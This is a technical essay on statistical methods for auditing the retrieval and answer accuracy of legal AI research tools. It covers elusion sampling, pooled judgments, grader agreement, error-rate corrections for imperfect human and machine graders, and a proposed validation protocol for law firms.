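Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the elusion test to RAG by sampling pairs of one question and one database passage, instead of the single documents sampled in document review. If the retriever doesn't return the passage for that question, the pair goes into the excluded pool. A pair is relevant if the passage contains evidence required to answer the question correctly. The auditor draws excluded pairs at random, has a lawyer judge whether each is relevant, and calculates an upper bound on the missed evidence with the same formulas as in document review.

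The test certifies that the retriever left little of the necessary evidence behind, but not that the model used that evidence faithfully. If the retriever returned the higher court's decision and the model didn't use it, the retriever would pass even though the lawyer's answer lacked the decision. If the product shows what it retrieved, auditors can catch this failure with little work by reading the 20 or so retrieved passages and noting any relevant ones that the answer left out. Similarly, the *Broiler Chicken* protocol took separate samples of the documents that reviewers had rejected and those that nobody had read.

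If two legal decisions state the same rule, an answer needs only one of them, and either will do. Counting the other as missed would make a good retriever look bad. An auditor can group such decisions and accept any one from the group, and list separately any decision that binds the court in question.

The excluded pool also contains only what is in the database, so a decision that the vendor never loaded cannot enter the sample. The same is true of an email that keyword filters removed before predictive coding began. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) gives the example of a query about *Counterman v. Colorado*, a US Supreme Court case, that required an index of all the state's case law. An elusion test on a smaller index could find no relevant decisions even though the tool missed most of the answer.

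### Reading nearly half the database for one question

Suppose the retriever has missed five relevant passages in an excluded pool of a million. If an auditor reads a random 45% of the pool, the chance of overlooking any one of them is 55%, and the chance of overlooking all five is about 0.55^5, or 5%. An auditor who wants to rule out five or more misses with 95% confidence therefore has to label about 45% of the pool and find nothing relevant. In general, to rule out m or more misses in a pool of N₀ passages, the auditor needs a clean sample of:

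N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

| Claim about one question, at 95% confidence | Share of the pool to label | Passages to label |
|---|---|---|
| No missed passages | 95% | 950,000 |
| At most one | 78% | 776,000 |
| At most four | 45% | 451,000 |
| At most 99 | 3% | 29,500 |

One lawyer reviewing fifty passages an hour would take about four and a half years to review 451,000. The result would still allow for four missed passages, one of which could be the controlling case. Choosing the passages more cleverly could reduce the number to review, but any method with the same guarantee needs at least 180,000 labels on average to pass a perfect retriever 95% of the time.

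A pool of a million passages is realistic. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin et al., 2026) lists two research collections of American case law, one with a million documents and one with 1.8 million. Retrieval systems usually split each document into several passages.

Spreading the sample over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 questions, each with five relevant passages in a database of a million. That makes a billion question-passage pairs, of which 5,000 are relevant. A retriever that found none of the 5,000 would have an elusion rate of 0.0005%, and a random sample of 3,000 excluded pairs would contain no relevant pairs more than 98% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recognise that relevant pairs may be rare and suggest that recall, or a certificate for each question, may be more meaningful than the share of all pairs missed. Certifying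 each question takes 451,000 labels, so designs that use fewer have to give up part of the guarantee.

### Sampling more heavily near the cutoff

A retriever returns the passages it ranks above a cutoff, so the relevant passages it misses are probably more common just below the cutoff than at the bottom of the ranking. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how an auditor can use this pattern by dividing the excluded pool into layers, for example by the retriever's score, and sampling more heavily from the layers more likely to contain relevant passages. Since the auditor knows the size of each layer, they can weight the results to represent the whole pool, as in any stratified sample. The guaranteed bound for the pool is the sum of the layers' bounds, each multiplied by that layer's share of the pool.

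Suppose the auditor reads all 10,000 passages just below the cutoff and a random 3,000 of the other 990,000. This takes 13,000 labels instead of 451,000. If none of the 3,000 is relevant, the other 990,000 could still include nearly 1,000 relevant passages at 95% confidence. If one is relevant, the estimate jumps from zero to 330, because each sampled passage represents 330. The auditor knows exactly how many of the first 10,000 passages are relevant, but is very unlikely to find a controlling case that the retriever ranked 500,000th.

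The missing protection matters most when the retriever fails to capture the question's meaning. In the study of public defenders' searches, queries written in the style of older keyword systems produced the highest share of unhelpful results, 38%. For such queries, the retriever's ranking is weak evidence of where the passages it missed are. An auditor who reads only the top layer can still report whether lowering the cutoff would have brought in more relevant passages.

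### Pooling the results of several systems

TREC, the series of search trials that Webber reanalysed, uses a different shortcut in which assessors judge a pool of the top results from several search systems. If five systems each contribute 100 passages, a lawyer has at most 500 to read for each question. The auditor then calculates each system's recall as the share of the pool's relevant passages that it retrieved.

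Pooling results from several systems produces a larger selected set, but labels from inside that set cannot bound how many relevant passages no system found, however many systems contribute. Recall measured against the pool is therefore likely to be too high if all the systems miss the same passages.

An auditor can use the overlap between systems to estimate roughly how many sources they all missed. Suppose one system finds eight relevant decisions and another finds six, with four in common. The second found half of the first system's decisions, so if the two search independently, it probably found about half of all the relevant decisions. Since it found six, there are probably about 12 in total, two more than the 10 the systems found between them. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. But two systems that both look for similar wording are not independent, because they tend to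 find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, so the estimate of what remains will be too low.

Pools can also penalise a new system unfairly, because auditors usually count unjudged passages as irrelevant. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measures this effect with six families of search models. For each family, the researchers removed the documents that only it had contributed and counted them as irrelevant. Across four collections, this reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems. Eighteen of the reversals were in two collections, and one collection had none. Judging the new documents each time a system joined removed all 19 errors. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't reveal documents that every system missed.

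An incomplete pool can cause a good answer to be recorded as a failure. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines tests in which a system should decline to answer if the retrieved text doesn't support an answer. If a better retriever finds a relevant passage that nobody has judged, the answer key treats the passage as irrelevant and a refusal as correct, so the system loses marks for answering correctly. The organisers of one such test acknowledge that they probably missed relevant passages and favoured the retriever they had used to build it. Language models can judge the unjudged passages at low cost, but a model may overlook the same passages as the system it is judging.

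### Authorities fixed in advance

An auditor can start with relevant passages that are already known instead of searching for rare ones. Experts write a question, list the authorities that a good answer needs, and check whether the tool finds them. If the tool finds all 59 authorities in a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that the tool's recall is above 95%. The sample can be this small because every item in it is relevant.

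The guarantee covers average recall over many questions, not any particular question, and it depends on how the experts found the authorities. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that relevant items found only among a tool's selections are not a random sample of all relevant items. If the experts compile their list with the product they are about to test, the list will also lack the authorities that the product tends to miss.

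Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, avoided this by starting from the text. They divided a manual for criminal trials in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages, drew some at random and wrote 100 questions, each meant to require one of those passages. They worded the questions as differently from the passages as they could. Of the three embedding models tested, Kanon 2 Embedder retrieved the intended passage for 86 questions, and the others for 53 and 52. Its exact 95% interval is 78% to 92%, well above the intervals for the other two. Isaacus, the researchers' own company, makes Kanon 2 Embedder, so a buyer would want an outsider to repeat the test.

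Their results also show how incomplete a fixed list can be. With OpenAI's embedding model and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system retrieved the intended passage for 52 questions but answered 77 correctly, and the retrieved text supported 96 of its answers. At least 73 answers must have been both correct and supported, so at least 21 of those lacked the intended passage, and other passages were evidently enough. A model that already knows the law can also answer correctly when retrieval fails. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) therefore scores retrieval separately, by whether the text comes from the right document and how many characters of the correct passage it includes.

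A list of relevant sources is harder to complete for case law, because many decisions may bear on one question. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to write questions based on real Canadian decisions, because privacy prevented access to questions from lawyers. Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. The team tested 46 combinations of search method, embedding model and passage length. The best combination found 46% of the listed decisions in its top ten results and 63% in its top 25, compared with 19% and 31% for plain keyword search.

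For 30 of the questions, experts then judged the decisions that four of the best systems had retrieved and added the relevant ones to the list. Recall fell for most of the systems. For example, if a system had found two of four listed decisions, and the experts added four more, of which it had found one, its recall would drop from 50% (2 of 4) to 38% (3 of 8). Only one pair of systems changed order. Recall measured against the original list therefore ranked the systems well, but it overstated how much of the relevant law most of them had found.

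Zhao and colleagues object to demanding every relevant decision, because even lawyers don't read them all and a subset may support a sound answer. That is a good reason not to treat 46% recall as a 54% failure rate. But missing a decision that binds the court is still a failure, so a list for an audit should mark which authorities are essential and which are interchangeable.

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) accounts for interchangeable sources by measuring claim recall. An expert's reference answer is split into separate claims, and claim recall is the share of those claims that the retrieved text supports, regardless of which passage supports them. If the reference answer contains five claims and the retrieved passages support four, claim recall is 80%. The weakness for legal work is that a passage from another state may support a claim word for word but have no authority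 in the relevant court.

Official records can also supply the list. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on invalidity searches, which look for earlier publications that could overturn a granted patent. The agents had to search patent collections, without a shortlist, for the references cited in official decisions on 80 patents. Across the benchmark's search tasks, agents found only a fraction of the listed references. For a separate test of whether inventions were new, the researchers merged the references that examiners at several patent offices had cited for the same invention. This works like pooling, with human examiners as the searchers. The researchers work for PatSnap, which sells patent software.

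| Test | Collection | What the system had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Butler | 4,876 passages from a criminal law manual | The passage behind each question | 52%, 53% and 86% for three embedding models |
| Zhao and colleagues | 588 Canadian documents | Decisions on a fixed list | 46% in the top ten and 63% in the top 25, for the best system |

The systems can't be ranked across the two tests because the tests define success too differently. Both collections are also far smaller than a commercial database, where more passages compete for the same few places in the results. None of the figures measures Westlaw's or LexisNexis's retrieval.

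Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* that legal RAG "remains a challenging application". They used bar exam and housing law questions, and their annotation process resembled legal research.

The wording of a question can affect whether a tool finds an authority, so one attempt may not be a fair test. Zhao and colleagues wrote eight variations of each starting question. Four kept the facts the same and changed only the focus or the person asking, and a robust system should find the same decisions for all four. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer two ways to count misses. Under the strict count, an authority is missed if the tool fails to find it with any one of the wordings. The average count is the share of wordings with which the tool fails. If the tool finds an authority with three of four wordings, that is one miss on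 the strict count and a quarter of a miss on the average count. The strict count suits a firm that wants its lawyers to get the same law however they phrase the question.

A buyer can also use fixed authorities without the vendor's help. Sampling the excluded pool requires access to the database and the retriever's rankings, but anyone with a subscription can ask a question and check whether the answer cites the essential case. If it doesn't, the buyer will know that the tool failed to give the lawyer the case, but not whether the retriever missed it or the model left it out.

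An audit can still miss authorities that no expert thought of. The US Labor Department's list of state unemployment rules, for instance, left out 135 that Afane and colleagues' system found. An audit based on that list alone would not have tested for them.

### Following citation links

A citator is a database that shows which later decisions cite a case and whether any of them overruled it. An auditor can start from the cases in an answer and trace both the decisions they cite and the decisions that cite them. In the opening example, if the higher court cited any of the three trial court decisions when it narrowed the rule, the citator would list the missing case. The auditor might read a few dozen decisions instead of hundreds of thousands of passages.

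Researchers also use existing citations as answer keys. In the CLERC collection, a system is given passages from American decisions with the citations removed and must find the cited cases. This provides 105,000 test questions without any expert labelling. Zhao and colleagues consider such tasks less representative of how people use legal research tools, since users don't search by entering a paragraph of a judgment with its citation removed.

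Butler and Butler raise a more basic objection, that a citation doesn't show two cases concern the same thing. Their example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail. Courts around the world still cite it for points of law that have nothing to do with snails or ginger beer. A test that pairs the facts of a case with every case it cites will therefore reject many sensible results and accept many useless ones. A lawyer still has to read the linked decisions and judge whether they matter to the question.

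Links are more useful for deciding where to look. The auditor can treat the decisions within one or two links of the answer's citations as a separate layer of the excluded pool, read most or all of that layer, and sample the rest of the pool lightly. This could catch a controlling case that the retriever ranked very low because of its wording. But the search has to start from the cases an answer cites, and in the 2024 study Westlaw's tool often relied on overruled cases without citing them. If an answer cites nothing, or only cases from the wrong line of authority, the links may never reach the controlling decision.

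## Who decides whether an answer is right?

An error rate is only as reliable as the judgments it is based on. A lawyer can judge an email in about a minute, but judging a research answer means knowing the law on the question and opening the cases the answer cites. This is why Williams objects that checking some generated work takes as much effort as redoing it. He regards human judgment as the most reliable way to score an open-ended legal answer, but also the hardest to scale.

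### The cost of checking

Properly checking a single answer often takes a lawyer as long as doing the research. If each takes three hours, the tool saves no time. An audit, however, checks only a sample. Suppose a firm asks its research tool 20,000 questions a year and redoes the research for 300 of the answers, at three hours each. That takes 900 hours, a little under half of one lawyer's working year. This is a real expense, but it would be the same if the firm asked 100,000 questions.

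The published audits also reduced the work of grading. Law firms wrote reference answers for Vals AI, so its graders did not have to research the law themselves. Each reference answer was used to grade five responses, four from AI products and one from lawyers, and at least two graders scored each response. About 200 reference answers therefore supported some 2,000 gradings. Magesh and colleagues call grading by hand expensive and time-consuming, but they had three people grade all 808 of their answers that way, including those from GPT-4, which they tested for comparison.

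Reference answers save the most work when many tools answer the same question, so they don't settle the objection. A question drawn at random from one firm's log has no reference answer, and only one tool has answered it, so someone has to research the question just to grade a single answer. The samples that best represent real use therefore take the most work to grade.

### How far do graders agree?

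In the 2024 study of Lexis and Westlaw, a second person regraded 48 answers as correct, incomplete or hallucinated, and agreed with the original verdict on 41 of them (85.4%).

Two people who graded at random would also agree some of the time. If each called 60% of answers right and 40% wrong, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

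A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The study's kappa was 0.77, which Magesh and colleagues reasonably call substantial. It implies that chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement. But 48 answers are few, and if they had been a simple random sample, the 95% interval for agreement would run from 72% to 94%.

Disagreement on 15% of answers also looks large beside a hallucination rate of 17%, the figure for Lexis+ AI. The rate can still be about right if the disagreements run equally in both directions and cancel out, but they won't cancel out if one grader is consistently stricter. An auditor should therefore publish how often each pair of verdicts occurred, since neither the percentage nor kappa shows whether one grader was stricter.

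Kappa can be low when errors are rare, even if graders agree on most answers. Suppose two graders each mark five of 100 answers as wrong, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the answers, but expected chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. Verma (2026) had this problem in *Is this Citation on Point?*, where three legal analysts judged whether ten citations in legal briefs supported the text. All three agreed on eight, but kappa was −0.07. Verma considers kappa unstable when one label dominates and prefers Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement in such cases. AC1 was 0.85 for the same judgments.

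The formulas give both numbers if one analyst dissented on each of the other two citations, so that no two analysts agreed on the rarer label. In an audit of a good tool, the rarer label is "wrong". A low kappa is a useful warning here because graders who never agree on which answers are wrong haven't established an error rate, however often they agree on the rest.

### Blinding and adjudication

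Graders should not know which product wrote an answer or what another grader decided. Vals AI removed links to each product's own sources but kept public links so that graders could still check the citations. Even so, the lawyers' short answers probably stood out from the software's long ones. Hiding an answer's origin also can't stop fluent writing from persuading a grader. Writing a reference answer beforehand helps, because somebody has to commit to a view of the law before seeing the tool's answer.

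When two graders disagree, an auditor can average their scores or ask a third person to decide, which is called adjudication. Vals AI averaged them, so a 3 and a 1 became a 2, which neither grader had given. A third grader reviewed only scores of zero. This protected products from unfair zeros, but it could only raise the averages because nobody reviewed high scores in the same way.

The graders gave at least one undeserved mark. When asked about campaign contribution limits, ChatGPT did not try to answer and suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website. That response earns no points under the rubric, but the graders awarded it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" according to Vals AI.

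An auditor who wants a pass-or-fail rate should send a third person every disagreement, along with a random sample of the answers that both graders passed. If two graders each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of the same errors. But an answer that reverses a court's holding and still sounds reasonable is likely to fool both graders, so the true figure could be much closer to 20%.

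### Correcting a rate for grading mistakes

A grader can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as wrong, which is recall applied to errors. Specificity is the share of right answers that the grader marks as right. The measured error rate combines the errors caught with the false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

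Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Suppose a grader marks 10% of answers as wrong and has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95%. The sensitivity is close to the best result for automated citation checking, and the specificity is an assumption. The true error rate is then (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.83 − 0.05), or about 6.4%. In 1,000 answers, about 64 are wrong and the grader catches 53 of them. It also marks 47 of the 936 right answers as wrong, so nearly half of the 100 answers it marks as wrong are right.

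The result depends heavily on the assumed specificity, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones:

| Specificity | True rate implied by a measured 10%, at 83% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 99% | 11.0% |
| 97% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 0% |

At any specificity below 90% the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that the grader's supposed accuracy doesn't fit the sample.

An auditor therefore has to measure the grader's accuracy against trusted verdicts, and this takes many of them. In a random sample of 200 answers with a true error rate of 6.4%, only about 13 are wrong, and the auditor has to estimate sensitivity from those. The grader would wrongly flag about nine of the other 187, so its specificity could be anywhere from 91% to 98%. Even with sensitivity fixed at 83%, the corrected error rate could then be anything from under 2% to nearly 10%. The 200 trusted verdicts on their own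 would put it between about 3.5% and 11%, so in this case correcting the machine's grades gives no more precise an estimate, even if there are thousands of them.

Weak graders magnify errors in the corrected rate because the correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses what happens as this denominator shrinks. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by five.

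According to the same analysis, one correction for grader error should not be applied to two tools. Suppose both tools are wrong 10% of the time, but the grader catches 83% of the first tool's errors and only 60% of the second's. If the grader's specificity is 95% for both, the measured error rates are 12.8% and 10.5%. Correcting both with the first tool's figures gives 10% and 7%, so the second tool looks better only because the grader misses more of its errors.

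### Can software check citations?

Liu and colleagues tested automated citation checking by planting errors in legal briefs. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, early enough that language models are unlikely to have written them. In half of the excerpts, they altered citations, quotations or descriptions of what a court had held. They also added 300 model-written descriptions of holdings. In all, 1,107 of 4,499 citations contained an error.

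They then gave 390 of these texts to AI agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The agent built on GPT-5 found the most errors, 84.4%, up from 58.2% when the same model worked without searching. (Williams quotes 83% from an earlier version of the study.) But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors.

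| Planted error | Found by the GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Case name that doesn't match the reference | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |

Both agents were good at finding invented cases, which a database search also finds, but worse at finding misstated holdings.

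The false alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong. If the 390 texts had the same share of wrong citations, the GPT-5 agent raised about 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations and Claude Code about six, though these figures are rough because one citation can be flagged more than once. At those rates, in a brief where 5% of citations were wrong, about one in ten of the GPT-5 agent's flags would be right, and about one in three of Claude Code's. Claude Code therefore roughly matches the 95% specificity assumed earlier, but not a sensitivity of 83%.

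Many mistakes came from limited access to the law. The test texts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, and the GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Liu and colleagues also examined errors that the GPT-5 agent had missed. In 37% of these cases, the agent had used up its limit of 30 steps before verifying the citation.

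Some of the agent's apparent false alarms were real errors. The lawyers had made mistakes of their own, such as writing "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers changed the answer key to count these as errors. The researchers found the mistakes by reviewing the GPT-5 agent's flags, so the changes may favour that agent slightly.

Better access to page numbers would not solve the whole problem. Verma gave 14 model configurations a passage and the text of the page it cited. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the change 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page, so that the text came from the right case but usually didn't support the statement, they detected the change 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma found that the models accepted a page on the right topic as support.

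Telling the models to check for support on that page helped, but it also raised the number of false alarms. Even without that instruction, the models had wrongly flagged 4% to 44% of valid citations in court opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most wrong pages. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the test's labels, because the three legal analysts agreed with those labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

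### Machine graders that share mistakes

A model can repeat a wrong answer, so the common shortcut of asking the same question twice and trusting an unchanged answer can fail badly. An earlier study had labeled 115 of the 300 model-written holdings sound because the model had been consistent. When Liu and colleagues checked all 300 on Westlaw, only 42 were right, so at least 73 of the 115 were wrong. Magesh and colleagues had rejected letting legal tools check themselves, because grading required close attention to what each authority said.

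Using a different model as the grader helps less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model graders overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. If the grader and the tool share an error, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. An auditor may not know which model a commercial research tool runs on, so they can't be sure of choosing an unrelated one.

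Panels of graders have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Nine independent graders with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the formula for clustered statements gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the shared mistakes with a small set of trusted examples, which brings people back into the process.

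### A few human grades and many machine grades

A small human sample can correct a large set of machine grades without anyone having to know the machine's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. A machine grades every answer, and people grade a random sample. For an error rate, the estimate is:

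human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate overall − machine rate in the sample)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the machine's grades count. Suppose the machine marks 10% of 10,000 answers as wrong. In a random sample of 200 of them, people mark 7% as wrong and the machine marks 11%. The sample has slightly too many answers that the machine marks as wrong, so the estimated error rate should come down from 7%. It is 6% with λ at 1, 6.5% with λ at 0.5, and still 7% with λ at 0, which ignores the machine's grades.

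If the machine grades far too strictly, it does so both in the sample and overall, so its bias cancels out on average. The original method kept λ at 1, but *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate machine grades can then make the interval wider than human grades alone would. Its improved version chooses λ from the data.

How much labour this saves depends on the grader. The figures below assume a true error rate of 6.4%, a very large number of machine grades and the best λ.

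| Machine grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | 200 human grades are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader in the earlier example | 83% | 95% | 340 |
| A much better grader | 95% | 99% | 1,060 |
| A grader that shares the tool's blind spots | 30% | 99% | 240 |

With λ fixed at 1, 200 human grades combined with the first grader would give only about as much precision as 210 human grades alone. The third grader saves little human grading, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people will find some of the errors it misses.

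That protection fails if the human sample is too small to include any of those errors. The human and machine verdicts then match, the correction is zero, and the calculation gives the machine's rate with a misleadingly narrow interval. Webber's "100%, plus or minus zero" had the same cause. Even if people and the machine agree on all 100 randomly chosen answers, the machine could still be misjudging 3% of the rest.

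### The race-blind charging study

California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from police reports that have had names and references to race and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested a program they had built that uses GPT-4.1 to remove these details. A document failed if even one remained. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, looked for missed details. A person also checked a random sample, because the two models might overlook the same things.

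They combined the two sets of verdicts with design-based supervised learning, which works like the previous method but lets some documents have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the chances are known. Of the 4,879 documents, 2,081 were short (under 250 words) and each had a 3.8% chance of selection. The other 2,798 were long and each had a 0.7% chance. The draw produced 103 documents, 78 short and 25 long.

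A sampled short document represents about 26 documents and a long one about 140. In the simplest version of the method, the corrected number of failures is:

failures found by the machine + sum of (human verdict − machine verdict) ÷ chance of selection

A verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose the machine's verdicts give a total of 200 failures. If the reviewer finds a missed name in a long document that the machine passed, the total rises by 140, to 340. If the reviewer also overturns one of the machine's failure verdicts in a short document, the total falls by 26, to 314.

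Walia and colleagues report that 3.3% of 1,067 narratives still contained something the law requires the program to remove. A person had read 103 documents instead of thousands. But the 1,067 narratives were all long documents in which nobody had already blacked out details, and 78 of the 103 documents the person read were short. Of the other 25, perhaps ten belong to the same group as the narratives, since only 1,067 of the 2,798 long documents qualified.

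That is too little to rule out shared blind spots. Even if the reviewer and the machine had agreed on all 25 long documents, the machine could still have misjudged up to 11% of long documents, at 95% confidence. A sample drawn mostly from long documents would have taken longer to read, but it would have tested the machine's error rate on those documents, which was the figure that mattered.

The result also depends on one reviewer's judgment. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, warns that it can be sensitive to errors in the human labels. Walia and colleagues also acknowledge that they had improved the program by studying its mistakes on the same narratives, so the 3.3% may be too low.

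### Sampling the answers that the machine passed

An auditor of a legal research tool can choose the sample for human review more deliberately by treating the machine grader like predictive coding software. The grader flags some answers as wrong and passes the rest, and the passed answers correspond to the documents that predictive coding excludes from review.

Suppose an automated checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. Lawyers read a random 200 of the flagged answers and find 106 wrong, which implies 530 wrong answers in that group. They also read a random 300 of the 9,000 passed answers and find four wrong, which implies another 120. The estimated error rate is 650 in 10,000, or 6.5%, based on 500 human verdicts.

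Most of the uncertainty is in the answers the grader passed. Four errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with as many as 270 errors in the whole pool of passed answers, at 95% confidence. An auditor who suspects that the grader tends to miss the tool's mistakes because it makes the same ones should therefore have the lawyers read more of the passed answers, even though most will be right.

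## What would a complete validation protocol look like?

According to Williams, the New York legal system tells lawyers to test AI tools for reliability although "the methods do not exist". The protocol below adapts many of its steps from court orders for document review and applies them to a legal research tool. It is a proposal that no court has adopted.

Suppose a law firm's lawyers ask a research tool 5,000 questions a quarter. (The firm's figures are invented.) To validate the tool, the firm would work through nine steps:

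1. It records the product's version and settings, and the three tasks for which its lawyers use the tool.
2. It defines the population as every answer the tool gave on those tasks during one quarter. There are 3,000 answers about the rule in a single state, 1,250 that compare several states, and 750 about whether a decision is still good law.
3. It writes down what counts as a serious error and how many errors it will allow, and leaves a dated copy with an outsider.
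4. It draws 181 answers at random from each task, or 543 in all.
5. Lawyers who have not seen the tool's answers research the 543 questions and write reference answers. The firm then mixes the tool's answers with some that lawyers wrote, and two people grade each one without knowing its origin.
6. Graders separately record whether each answer left out an essential authority.
7. The firm reports an upper bound on the error rate for each task.
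8. It discloses every verdict and the text of every answer with a serious error, after removing client details.
9. It sets an expiry date of six months, or earlier if the vendor changes the tool or the relevant law changes.

### Fixing the tool, the questions and the errors

Because the firm samples answers that its lawyers have already received, the vendor must confirm in writing that it did not change the model, the retriever or the hidden instructions during the quarter. If any of these changed, the firm keeps only the answers given after the change.

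The result describes last quarter's answers. It applies to next quarter's only if the tool and the questions stay much the same.

The definition of an error has to cover more than invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes asking whether the cited authority supports the claim, given the jurisdiction, date, court, stage of the case and current status of the source. The firm could count an answer as a serious error if it fails that test in a way that might change a lawyer's advice.

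Writing down the definition of an error before testing matters because an evaluator who chose it after seeing the results could present the same model as the best or the worst. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four language models on 510 contracts. Among correctly detected clauses, the share with content errors ranged only from 50.9% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56.5% for the worst model. When the count also included invented clauses, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest error rate, 65.5%.

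### How many errors can a tool make and still pass?

The firm relies on the tool for a task only if it can show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of answers contain a serious error. It can test 59 answers and allow no serious errors, test 124 and allow up to two, or test 181 and allow up to four. Each limit is the highest that keeps the chance of passing a tool with a true error rate of 5% at or below 5%. Such a tool would average nine serious errors in 181 answers and make four or fewer only 4.9% of the time.

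The table gives the chance of passing at different true error rates, with a larger test added for comparison:

| True rate of serious errors | 0 allowed in 59 | 2 allowed in 124 | 4 allowed in 181 | 9 allowed in 311 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 87% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 3% | 17% | 28% | 37% | 54% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

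The user's risk is that a bad tool passes. All four tests limit that risk to 5% for any tool whose true rate is 5% or more. The vendor's risk is that a good tool fails, and the tests differ greatly in how often that happens. A tool with a true rate of 2%, well below the 5% limit, would fail the 59-answer test 70% of the time and the 181-answer test 30% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing the 59-answer test, a tool would need a true rate below 0.2%.

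Factory inspectors who accept or reject a batch based on a sample call these consumer's risk and producer's risk. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes their operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of accepting a batch against its share of defective items. Each column of the table gives five points on such a curve.

The Future Society/IEEE observe that in document review, the requesting party usually wants a larger sample and the producing party a smaller one. Unlike the producing party, a vendor with a good tool benefits from a larger sample, because a few unlucky errors are then less likely to make the tool fail. Only a vendor with a bad tool gains from a small test, since a tool with an 8% error rate is several times more likely to pass with 59 answers than with 181.

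### The same rule in financial auditing

Auditors have used this arithmetic for decades. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment. The auditor draws a sample of payments and counts the deviations, which are payments without approval. Auditors call this attribute sampling because each item either has the attribute or lacks it. The auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would not change the audit plan, and then checks whether the sample's upper limit on the deviation rate is below it.

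The current American standard is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the sample is 60 items. If the sample contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true rate exceeds 5%. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the American accountants' guide to audit sampling, puts the upper limit on the true rate in that case at 7.7%, so even one deviation is too many for a 5% limit.

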